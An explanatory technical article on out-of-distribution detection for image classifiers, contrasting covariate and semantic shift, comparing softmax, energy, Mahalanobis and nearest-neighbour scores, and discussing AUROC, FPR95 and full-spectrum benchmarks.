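# Covariate shift and semantic shift as triggers for refusing unfamiliar inputs

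## Two kinds of unfamiliar input and how a refusal rule works

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list and train a model on labelled examples of every class on it. The trained model then gives any picture a label from that list, even if the picture shows something the list leaves out. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to make such a system withhold its answer when an input differs too much from the training data. The "distribution" is the population of inputs that the training examples came from. Withholding the answer is called refusal, rejection or abstention.

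A classifier has three labels, "dog", "cat" and "horse", and was trained on ordinary colour photographs. It should label an ordinary photo of a dog "dog". For most purposes it should also give that label to a pencil sketch of a dog, which looks nothing like the training photos but still has a correct label on the list. A photo of a wolf, taken in the same light and at the same distance as the dog photos, has no correct label on the list, so the system should refuse it. It should also refuse a page of printed text, which is usually the easy case. The sketch and the wolf are harder because the sketch looks stranger than the wolf, so a system that refuses whatever looks strange will refuse the sketch and label the wolf "dog".

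### Covariate shift and semantic shift

If x is an input and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often inputs like x turn up, and p(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given x. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x). Inputs look different, or a different machine records them, but the correct labels stay the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

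Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift by their label sets. Under semantic shift, the correct labels of new inputs come from a set that shares no members with the trained set. Cartoons and sketches of known objects are examples of covariate shift, because only their form changes and their labels stay in the trained set.

Both definitions concern the true label, not the model's output. A sketch of a dog has the true label "dog" even if the classifier labels it "horse". Detecting inputs that the model would get wrong, whatever the cause, is a different task called failure detection.

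An input is familiar if it belongs to a trained class, whatever it looks like. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, applies the same rule, so a blurry dog still counts as familiar. The sketch is a covariate-shifted familiar input. The wolf and the page of text are new-class inputs. The wolf is a near one because it resembles the training data, and the page of text is a far one. Papers mostly write ID for familiar inputs, csID for covariate-shifted familiar ones and OOD for new-class ones. Far cases tend to be easier to detect because, as *COOkeD* (2025) describes them, they differ from the training data in appearance as well as in class.

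### Why rarity cannot separate them

An obvious plan is to estimate how common each input is under the training distribution and refuse the rare ones. The overall frequency of an input breaks down by class:

p(x) = Σ p(x|y) p(y), summed over all classes y.

In training, the sum runs over dog, cat and horse. Suppose that after deployment one picture in ten shows a wolf and the rest are as before. The new frequencies are

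p′(x) = 0.9 p(x) + 0.1 p(x|wolf),

which differ from the old ones wherever wolf pictures differ from the old mixture. So a new class changes p(x) as well. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, put it in one line: "shift in P(Y) naturally triggers shift in P(X)". Now suppose that no wolves arrive but one dog picture in ten is a sketch. The term p(x|dog) changes, and p(x) changes with it. Someone who observes only that p(x) has moved cannot tell which of these two things happened.

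The problem is worse for a single input. The training density is close to zero at the sketch, because the training set contained no sketches, but it may be considerable at the wolf, which shares its fur, ears and background with many dogs. Ranking by rarity therefore puts the sketch and the wolf in the wrong order. Hsu and colleagues conceded that a model generally cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift, and settled for estimating only whether an input comes from the training distribution.

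Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that density can fail to identify anomalies even when the model of p(x) is exact, because the value of a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one changes the densities, and possibly their ranking, though the pictures are the same. Using density to find anomalies therefore assumes that one description of the input is the right one, and people who use it rarely state that assumption.

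### The rule: a score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. A function S(x) gives each input a familiarity score, and a threshold λ turns the score into a decision:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, give the classifier's answer;
- if S(x) < λ, refuse.

After a refusal something else has to happen. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual assumption, that the decision passes to a human. (The "full spectrum" of their title means that the detector should catch new classes and also accept covariate-shifted familiar inputs.)

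The rule makes a false alarm when it refuses an input that the system could have answered correctly, such as the sketch. It makes a miss when it answers an input from a new class, such as by labeling the wolf "dog". Raising λ produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

Developers commonly set λ using only familiar data, choosing the value that accepts 95% of it. This avoids the need for a representative sample of everything outside the list, which nobody can collect. But the 95% rate holds only for inputs like those used to set the threshold. It isn't guaranteed for sketches if that data contained none, and no choice of familiar data guarantees how often the rule will refuse wolves.

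### Three basic scores

A classifier's last step produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that sum to one. The oldest of the basic scores, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is the largest of these probabilities:

S(x) = max exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ).

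Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the negative energy, which uses the same logits but skips the division:

S(x) = log Σ exp(fⱼ).

The general formula has a temperature parameter, which we set to 1 here. The two scores below use invented logits for the four pictures.

| Input | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Negative energy |
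|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 9, 4, 2 | 0.992 | 9.01 |
| Dog sketch | 5, 3, 2 | 0.844 | 5.17 |
| Wolf photo | 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 8.02 |
| Page of text | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992 | 4.01 |

For the dog photo, the exponentials are about 8,103, 55 and 7, which sum to 8,165. Dividing the first by the sum gives 0.992, and the logarithm of the sum is 9.01.

The page of text gets the same softmax score as the dog photo because each of its logits is exactly 5 lower, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on their overall level, so it ranks the page of text last. Liu and colleagues found a real pair of this kind with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 picture and a photo of a house number got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

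The wolf ranks above the sketch in both columns, so no threshold on either score can accept the sketch while refusing the wolf. The numbers are made up, but they follow from the argument about rarity, because the wolf resembles the training photos and the sketch does not.

Hsu and colleagues offer an explanation for why softmax probabilities are so high on unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's probability for "dog" is conditional on the input belonging to the training distribution. Suppose the probability that an input is from that distribution is only 0.1, and the probability that it is both from that distribution and a dog is 0.09. The conditional probability is then 0.09/0.1, or 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already seen this effect in a network for handwritten digits, which gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Its top probabilities for real digits were usually higher, though,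 and a score for refusing inputs only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

Distance scores look one step earlier in the network, at the features, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. For an input with features z, the score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

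S(x) = max over classes of −(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance makes distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature scores −2²/4 = −1, while one 2 units away along the second scores −2²/0.25 = −16.

This assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features, rejected it, and proposed a score that doesn't need it. They scale every feature vector to length one, sort the training examples by distance from the new input, and use the negative of the distance to the k-th closest as the score. With k = 3 and sorted distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is −0.5. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50.

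### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Published results mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random new-class input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of new-class inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

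Suppose five familiar inputs score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five new-class inputs score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The familiar input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one familiar and one new-class input, so AUROC is 84%. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the familiar inputs, which here means all five, so the threshold must drop to 3. The new-class inputs scoring 7, 5 and 4 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 60%.

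If the familiar input scoring 3 was a dog sketch, leaving it out of the test would raise AUROC to 95% (19 of 20 pairs) and move the threshold up to 6. Only one new-class input would then pass, so FPR95 would fall to 20%. Including that one sketch triples the measured rate of misses, an effect that can't be measured with a test set that lacks such inputs.

The two measures can also disagree about which detector is better. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax with energy on their CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six sets of new-class images fell from 51% to 33%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers, FPR95 fell from 48% to 36%, but AUROC got slightly worse. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many nobody would use, whereas FPR95 uses only one.

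A score with a better average can also do worse on a particular dataset. Sun and colleagues compared the distance scores on one CIFAR-10 network. The Mahalanobis score accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of scenes, while their nearest-neighbour score accepted 28% and 48%. Over five datasets, the nearest-neighbour score accepted fewer unfamiliar inputs on average, 29% against 38%, but the Mahalanobis score would have been the better choice for someone concerned mainly with house numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and likewise found none that was best on every dataset.

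Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or novel, and on which group is "positive". The sources for the three basic scores use high values for familiar inputs. Zhang and colleagues use high scores for novel inputs and treat new-class inputs as the positives. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) also uses high scores for novelty. Reversing both conventions together leaves AUROC unchanged but not FPR95, which becomes the share of familiar inputs refused when the detector catches 95% of new-class ones. In the ten-input example, this changes FPR95 from 60% to 40%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, can change more. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit tests, the same detector had an AUPR of 76% with familiar inputs as positives and 98% with new-class inputs as positives. In what follows, a higher score means more familiar, and familiar inputs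 are the positives.

### Where the vocabulary came from

Part of the confusion arose because related fields developed separately. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of training on one dataset and using others as the unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in open-set recognition were already working on much the same problem, but they usually held back some classes of a single dataset. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) say the two fields exchanged few ideas, even though methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. Robustness research also developed separately. In its tests, the classes stay fixed while the appearance changes, and models are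 scored on answering correctly, so the dog sketch that a detection researcher might want a model to refuse was an ordinary input to classify.

Yang and colleagues' survey places anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection in a common framework. It sorts them by four questions: which shift the system should detect, whether the familiar data contain one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once or trains first and receives new inputs later. In this framework, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are essentially the same task, which is to detect semantic shift while still classifying familiar inputs correctly.

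The terms are not fully standardized. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) unchanged. That definition does not fit the wolf example, because a new class normally changes p(x). Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should ever refuse an input because of its appearance alone. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that it sometimes should, because a severe enough change in appearance can make the classification task ill-posed even when the classes stay the same.

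## Deciding what the refusal should catch

Most researchers agree that a refusal rule for the dog, cat and horse classifier should catch the wolf. They disagree about the sketch and about ordinary dog photos that the classifier mislabels. Researchers use three targets, and a detector that does well on one can do badly on another, so anyone building or judging a refusal rule has to pick a target before testing.

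Under the new-class target, the rule should refuse inputs whose correct label is missing from the list and accept everything else, whatever it looks like. Yang, Zhou and Liu's full-spectrum detection and the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark both use this target. The argument for it is that the classifier should handle changes in appearance itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject most current detectors but agree that, for many uses, a model should cope with noisy images or scans from other hospitals instead of merely flagging them. They add that engineers design networks to keep predictions the same when appearance changes, so it is strange to look for signs of that change in the predictions.

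Under the failure target, the rule should refuse any input that this particular model would get wrong, whatever the reason. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, and Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, defend this target. Jaeger and colleagues point out that papers usually introduce detectors as protection against a classifier's mistakes but then test whether they can detect inputs from another dataset. The usual test rewards a detector for accepting an ordinary photo that the classifier mislabels, because the photo is not an outlier. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and language, describes recent research as moving from new-class detection towards failure detection.

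Under the validated-conditions target, the rule should refuse any input that departs from the conditions in which someone checked the model, even if the answer would have been right. Hsu and colleagues come close to this, since they estimate only whether an input belongs to the training distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* likewise counts some images of familiar classes as inputs to catch, because they contain artefacts that were absent from training and that lower accuracy. The reasoning is that an accuracy of 95% applies to the images it was measured on, and the accuracy on images from a new scanner is unknown until someone measures it. The paper also cites US and EU regulatory guidance on the need to handle out-of-distribution inputs, though a system can handle an unusual input without refusing it.

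### One X-ray, three targets

Suppose a hospital trains a model to label chest X-rays "enlarged heart" or "no finding" and validates it on images from its own machine. The model then receives an X-ray from another hospital's machine, which produces images with different contrast. The patient has an enlarged heart, so the correct label is one of the model's two labels and the change is a covariate shift.

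Suppose first that the model correctly answers "enlarged heart". The system should accept the image under the new-class and failure targets, but refuse it under the validated-conditions target, because nobody has tested the model on that machine. Refusing would be a false alarm if judged by the model's answer, but correct under the hospital's policy.

Now suppose the model wrongly answers "no finding". Under the new-class target, the detector should still accept the image, so the system gives the wrong answer and a test of the detector alone records a success. The mistake appears only in the classifier's accuracy figures. Under the failure target, the detector should now refuse the image. It should also refuse under the validated-conditions target, but for the same reason as before, which is unrelated to the mistake.

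Two more X-rays complete the comparison.

| X-ray | New classes | Failures | Validated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospital, read correctly | accept | accept | refuse |
| Other hospital, misread | accept | refuse | refuse |
| Own hospital, misread | accept | refuse | accept |
| Own hospital, collapsed lung (not on the list) | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The right decision can also change over time. If the hospital retrains the model on images from the second machine and the model stops misreading them, the failure target switches from "refuse" to "accept". If the hospital only validates the existing model on those images and is satisfied with the results, the validated-conditions target switches to "accept" even though the model hasn't changed. The new-class target changes only when someone changes the list of labels.

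In this example, the easiest target to meet is refusing inputs from outside the validated conditions. The image file normally records which machine took the picture, so checking that record would be enough to refuse both of the other hospital's X-rays without a familiarity score. A score is needed to catch departures from those conditions that the record does not show, such as ink on a photograph of skin.

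The failure target is harder to meet than it looks, because if the model is in effect guessing on the other hospital's X-rays, it will get some right by luck, and no score can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. A working rule can only estimate the probability of an error and refuse when that probability is too high.

### Ranking detectors by the model's own mistakes

Averly and Chao say the rule should accept an input if the classifier's label f(x) equals the true label y, and refuse it otherwise. The rule should therefore refuse every input from a new class. It should also refuse any input from a known class that the classifier mislabels, whether or not the input's appearance has changed.

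Two simpler policies are then special cases: accepting every covariate-shifted familiar input, which is correct if the classifier labels them all correctly, and refusing every one, which is correct if it mislabels them all. Averly and Chao checked these assumptions with two classifiers for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was ResNet-50, a common image network, and the other was a version of CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The last two columns below give the share of images accepted when the threshold on the maximum softmax score is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos.

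| Images of ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | ResNet-50 accepted | CLIP accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photos, collected a decade later | 72.4% | 59.5% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% | 71.6% | 92.3% |
| Photos selected because a classifier got them wrong | 0.0% | 22.8% | 81.5% | 89.5% |

ResNet-50 misclassifies about three in four sketches, so accepting every sketch lets through many wrong answers, while refusing them all discards the quarter it gets right. CLIP classifies the renditions much more accurately, and the rule also accepts many more of them. Someone who wanted to catch every change of appearance would score the rule as a worse detector with CLIP, even though the classifier had improved.

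Averly and Chao then compared five scores: the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, energy, a score based on gradients (GradNorm) and one that combines features with logits (ViM). The maximum softmax probability was best at catching misclassified familiar photos with every classifier. It was also generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones on covariate-shifted images. For detecting new classes, no score was best overall when results were averaged over eight datasets. Softmax tended to fall behind on this task with the most accurate classifiers but did best with CLIP. The energy score beat softmax in Liu and colleagues' new-class tests, but it does worse than softmax at catching the classifier's own mistakes. Averly and Chao find this unsurprising, because training optimizes the softmax output to avoid misclassification.

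They also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the easier it is to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Part of that trend comes from how their measure, F1, is calculated. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted images that the classifier gets right) with recall (the share of correctly classified images that the rule accepts). A rule that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). On the renditions, this gives 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for CLIP, even though the rule detects no mistakes. Comparisons between scores on the same classifier do not have this problem. On familiar photos, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was an exception to the trend, because it was more accurate than many of the other networks but its mistakes were harder to catch.

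Targeting failures also changes how a developer should set the threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 familiar photos right, and the 16 lowest scores belong to 12 mistakes and 4 correct answers. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the photos can refuse only 5. One that accepts 95% of the *correctly classified* photos can refuse all 16, because only 4 of the 80 correct answers are among them. When Averly and Chao set the threshold this way, all five scores also caught more new-class inputs, and the maximum softmax probability improved the most.

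Jaeger and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions, including wildlife cameras, tissue slides and corrupted images. They recommend measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the rule accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. For example, suppose the classifier gets four inputs right, right, wrong and right, ranked from most to least familiar. Accepting the top one, two, three and four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of about 0.15. If the mistake had ranked last, the average would be about 0.06.

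AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, which matters because some detectors require retraining the classifier. If that retraining adds mistakes that are easy to spot, the method can look good on a measure that only compares the scores of right and wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues found something similar with ConfidNet, which learns to predict how likely the classifier is to be right. ConfidNet ranked mistakes better than a softmax score averaged over many randomized runs of the network. But the version of the network used for those runs was more accurate, and the averaged score had the better AURC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

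None of the published methods tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. Methods from the out-of-distribution literature did best on new classes very different from the training classes, but lost most of that advantage on similar ones, and softmax did better under covariate shift. Softmax scores used this way are best computed at 64-bit precision, because at the usual 32 bits many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, the extra precision raised the AUROC for catching mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%.

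Softmax is close to the best method available, but it is not safe. When a convolutional network classified tissue slides, the average error rate among inputs accepted by softmax was 1.0% for slides like those used in training and 14.3% for slides from a hospital absent from training. Some of that increase comes from the classifier making more mistakes, but the score did not flag enough of them. This is a good argument for the validated-conditions target, at least until someone has checked the model on the new hospital's images.

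### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues make the more basic criticism that scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and an output-based score measures how unsure the network is about which listed label to assign. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and they argue that adjusting the formulas cannot change that.

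Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified those with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The training task didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, since features that separate cats from trucks were enough. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

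In other cases the features contain useful information, but it is hard to find without examples of the new classes. When Li and colleagues used such examples to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of new classes made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which new classes will appear. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in a document classifier. A detector fitted without examples of the new class reached an AUROC of 82–91%, while a linear classifier given labelled examples reached 96–99% on the same signals.

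Output-based scores have a different weakness, which is that a network can be unsure about familiar images and confident about things it wasn't trained to recognize. Many ImageNet photos contain several objects, so a network can reasonably be unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues could not distinguish the uncertainty scores of striped textures from those of ordinary ImageNet photos. Across 14 networks, the output-based scores accepted over 60% of new-class images on average at the usual 95% threshold.

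More training data does not fix this. Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, and in Li and colleagues' experiment this made detection worse. A perfect model of the training data does not fix it either, for a reason separate from the coordinate problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and new ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. The numbers −1 and 1 have the same density under the familiar curve, although 1 is much more likely to be new. Scoring by density gives an AUROC of about 86%. Scoring smaller numbers as more familiar gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the new inputs will come from.

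The obvious fix is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It flagged bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* reports more generally that detectors trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar data tend to do better but need complete and accurate labels.

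The best reply to Li and colleagues comes from the failure target. Jaeger and colleagues supply the argument, as do Averly and Chao, though both papers came before Li and colleagues' paper. Preventing wrong answers doesn't require knowing which distribution an input came from. There may be good reason to refuse a familiar photo if the network is uncertain between two labels, and no reason to refuse an unusual photo that it classifies correctly. For this purpose, uncertainty about the label is close to the right quantity, and the results for softmax support that.

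One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that whether accepting an input is a mistake depends on the target. They trained a language model on Multi-NLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted it as a failure that uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the examples in another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so all of its examples should be accepted under the new-class target. Under the failure target, every example that the model gets right should be accepted.

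This reply does not solve the problem with the dogs, however. A dog confidently labelled "cat" is a mistake under every target, and a score computed from features that mix up the two animals will miss it. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker against failure detection on familiar classes, but still strong for new classes whose distinguishing features the classifier had no reason to learn. Even there, they go too far in calling the error irreducible, because they estimated it by training a *linear* classifier on one network's features. A developer can use a more flexible classifier or add a second network that learned more classes. Larger networks with broader training did reduce the error in their own tests, but slowly, and the largest still had an error of over 5% by this measure on one hard set of new classes.

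### Where the two shifts run together

All three targets assume that someone can say whether an input is new. A classifier trained on photos of dogs and vehicles might be shown a cat. If its two labels mean "dog" and "vehicle", neither is correct, and the cat belongs to a new class. If they mean "animal" and "vehicle", and dogs were the only animals in the training photos, then "animal" is correct and the cat is an unusual-looking member of a known class. The photos and the network can be identical in both cases, so whether the cat belongs to a new class depends only on what the developers intend the first label to cover.

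Jaeger and colleagues draw the line this way too. For a classifier of apes and bears, they treat an ape of an unseen breed as a covariate shift and a meerkat as a new class. Where the line falls affects which detector looks better. Using a vision transformer and CIFAR-100, they tested held-out members of broad categories, like the cat that should be called "animal". The average error rate among accepted inputs was 7.0% for softmax and 15.8% for the Mahalanobis score. With new classes from CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis did better, at 21.9% against 23.8% for softmax.

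A developer therefore has to write down what each label covers before deciding whether the cat is a false alarm or a miss. A car that brakes for any animal should accept the cat as an animal, but an app that identifies dogs should not accept it as a dog. Under the validated-conditions target, the cat should be refused whatever the labels cover, because nobody validated the model on cats. The developer still has to decide how much an input can differ from the validation photos before the model refuses it, since a new breed of dog was absent from those photos too.

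Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding whether an image is new with the sorites paradox. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? Existing benchmarks have to draw a line somewhere, sometimes with odd results, such as counting an "African bush elephant" as new to a model that knows "African elephant". The researchers propose measuring how much each image differs from the training data in meaning and in appearance, without first deciding whether it is new.

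Long and colleagues start with CLIP, which places pictures and captions in a shared feature space. They write captions in sets of three: a starting caption, one with a different object in the same style, and one with the same object in a different style. From these they learn a rotation of the feature space, after which the first half of the features should change mainly with the object and the second half mainly with the style. Because CLIP aligns pictures with captions, they can apply the same rotation to photographs. They then measure the distance from a test picture to its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K picture, separately in each half. The distance in the first half is the picture's semantic shift, and the distance in the second is its covariate shift. They divide each shift into eight levels, which makes 64 groups, and sort about 11.6 million pictures from the larger ImageNet-21K collection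 into them.

The separation works fairly well. CLIP classified ImageNet-1K photos with 67.5% accuracy using only the "meaning" half, against 70.1% using all its features. Its accuracy with only the "appearance" half was 7.3%, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so some meaning remains in that half.

Long and colleagues then tested how well eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier separated each group from ordinary ImageNet-1K test photos. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points between the smallest and largest shifts in meaning. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because it shows that a score can measure the wrong quantity and still track the right one when the new class is different enough. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift. Long and colleagues made the generated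 pictures with an image generator to add more extreme styles.

| Detector | Meaning, real photos | Appearance, real photos | Meaning, generated pictures | Appearance, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

In real photos, a stranger appearance made new classes slightly harder to detect. In generated pictures, it made them easier to detect with softmax and both distance scores. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in appearance interferes with recognizing the content, while an extreme style, such as a paper cut-out, is enough on its own to make a picture look unfamiliar to a detector. The second effect is a problem for anyone who wants a detector to refuse only new classes, because it would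 make the detector refuse the dog sketch.

The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about that sketch. Among the real photos, the group with the most familiar meaning and the strangest appearance is empty, and the group one step less strange in appearance has nine pictures. The generated set has 5,000 pictures in every group, but detectors may also be reacting to traces left by the image generator. Even with grading, someone has to define meaning and choose the level at which the system should start refusing. Long and colleagues count backgrounds such as snow and beaches as part of a picture's meaning because ImageNet-21K has labels for them, but another developer might call a change of background a covariate shift.

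### Matching the target to the purpose

The choice of target depends on what happens when the system wrongly answers or wrongly refuses. A system can also combine targets. For example, a hospital could use the machine record to refuse X-rays from untested machines, then apply a failure score to the rest.

| Purpose of refusing | Target | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Find things missing from the label list, such as an unlisted species in wildlife photos | New classes | Accepting an unlisted thing under a listed name |
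| Keep a classifier usable across cameras and styles that it already reads well | New classes | Refusing a familiar thing because it looks different |
| Keep wrong answers from users when a person can take the refused cases | Failures | Accepting an input that the model gets wrong, whatever the cause |
| Keep a system within the conditions in which someone has tested it | Validated conditions | Accepting an input from untested conditions, even if the answer is right |

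## Testing for false alarms on familiar things that look different

Someone who chooses the new-class target wants the rule to accept the dog sketch. A standard test can't show whether it will, because all the familiar images in it are ordinary ones from the same source as the training data. The tester can check by running the test twice. The first run compares ordinary familiar images with images of new classes. The second adds covariate-shifted images of the trained classes to the familiar side and keeps everything else the same, including the model, the score and the new-class images. Any difference between the two results then comes from the added images.

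With AUROC, the difference is easy to interpret. If a share w of the familiar images are shifted, the result of the second run is a weighted average:

AUROC(all) = (1 − w) × AUROC(ordinary) + w × AUROC(shifted).

The earlier example with ten inputs follows this formula. Its four ordinary familiar inputs scored higher than the new-class inputs in 95% of pairs, while the sketch scored higher than two of the five new-class inputs, or 40%. One familiar input in five was a sketch, so the overall AUROC was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

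Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures the rate of false alarms. As the earlier example showed, adding a shifted image to the familiar set lowers the FPR95 threshold, so the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs. A deployed system usually has a threshold set beforehand on ordinary images, so the shift leads it to refuse familiar things instead. With a threshold of 6, set on the four ordinary inputs, it refuses the sketch.

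A complete test therefore also involves fixing the threshold on ordinary data and counting the refusals in each shifted set. Averly and Chao's acceptance rates come from this kind of test, in which the softmax rule with ResNet-50 refused about 34% of sketches. That figure includes sketches the classifier would have mislabelled, so it overstates false alarms in the strict sense. The benchmarks below have the same limitation because they treat every familiar image as one the system should accept.

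### DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID

Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum detection, built the first three benchmarks for this second run. Each has four groups of images.

| Benchmark | Ordinary familiar | Shifted familiar | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST handwritten digits | House numbers (SVHN), postal digits (USPS) | Letters (notMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, scenes |
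| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 photos | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ImageNet photos of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from the Valencia region | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | MNIST, CIFAR-10, textures, Tiny ImageNet |

DIGITS uses a small network trained on MNIST. House numbers and postal digits show the same ten digits, so the system should accept them. The notMNIST letters are new classes, but they have the same style of background as MNIST. The table gives AUROC before and after the house numbers and postal digits were counted as familiar.

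| New classes | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.77 → 32.54 | 99.67 → 25.49 | 88.44 → 79.10 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 99.44 → 39.71 | 99.90 → 37.64 | 99.72 → 60.42 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 98.68 → 52.22 | 99.88 → 50.95 | 99.30 → 67.96 |

An AUROC of 25%, far below chance, means that a random digit from the enlarged familiar set got a lower energy-based score than a random letter about three times in four. At the usual 95% threshold, the energy rule accepted 1.77% of the letters in the first run and 99.99% in the second.

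The Mahalanobis and energy labels may be swapped in the first-run table. That table lists Mahalanobis before energy, while the second-run table lists energy first, and its "Mahalanobis" figures stay close to the softmax figures, as one would expect of energy. If so, energy started at 88.44 on the letters and still lost 63 points. Some printed averages are also wrong. The near average for softmax in the first run is given as 96.06, but its two rows average 94.1, so the figures for individual datasets are safer to use.

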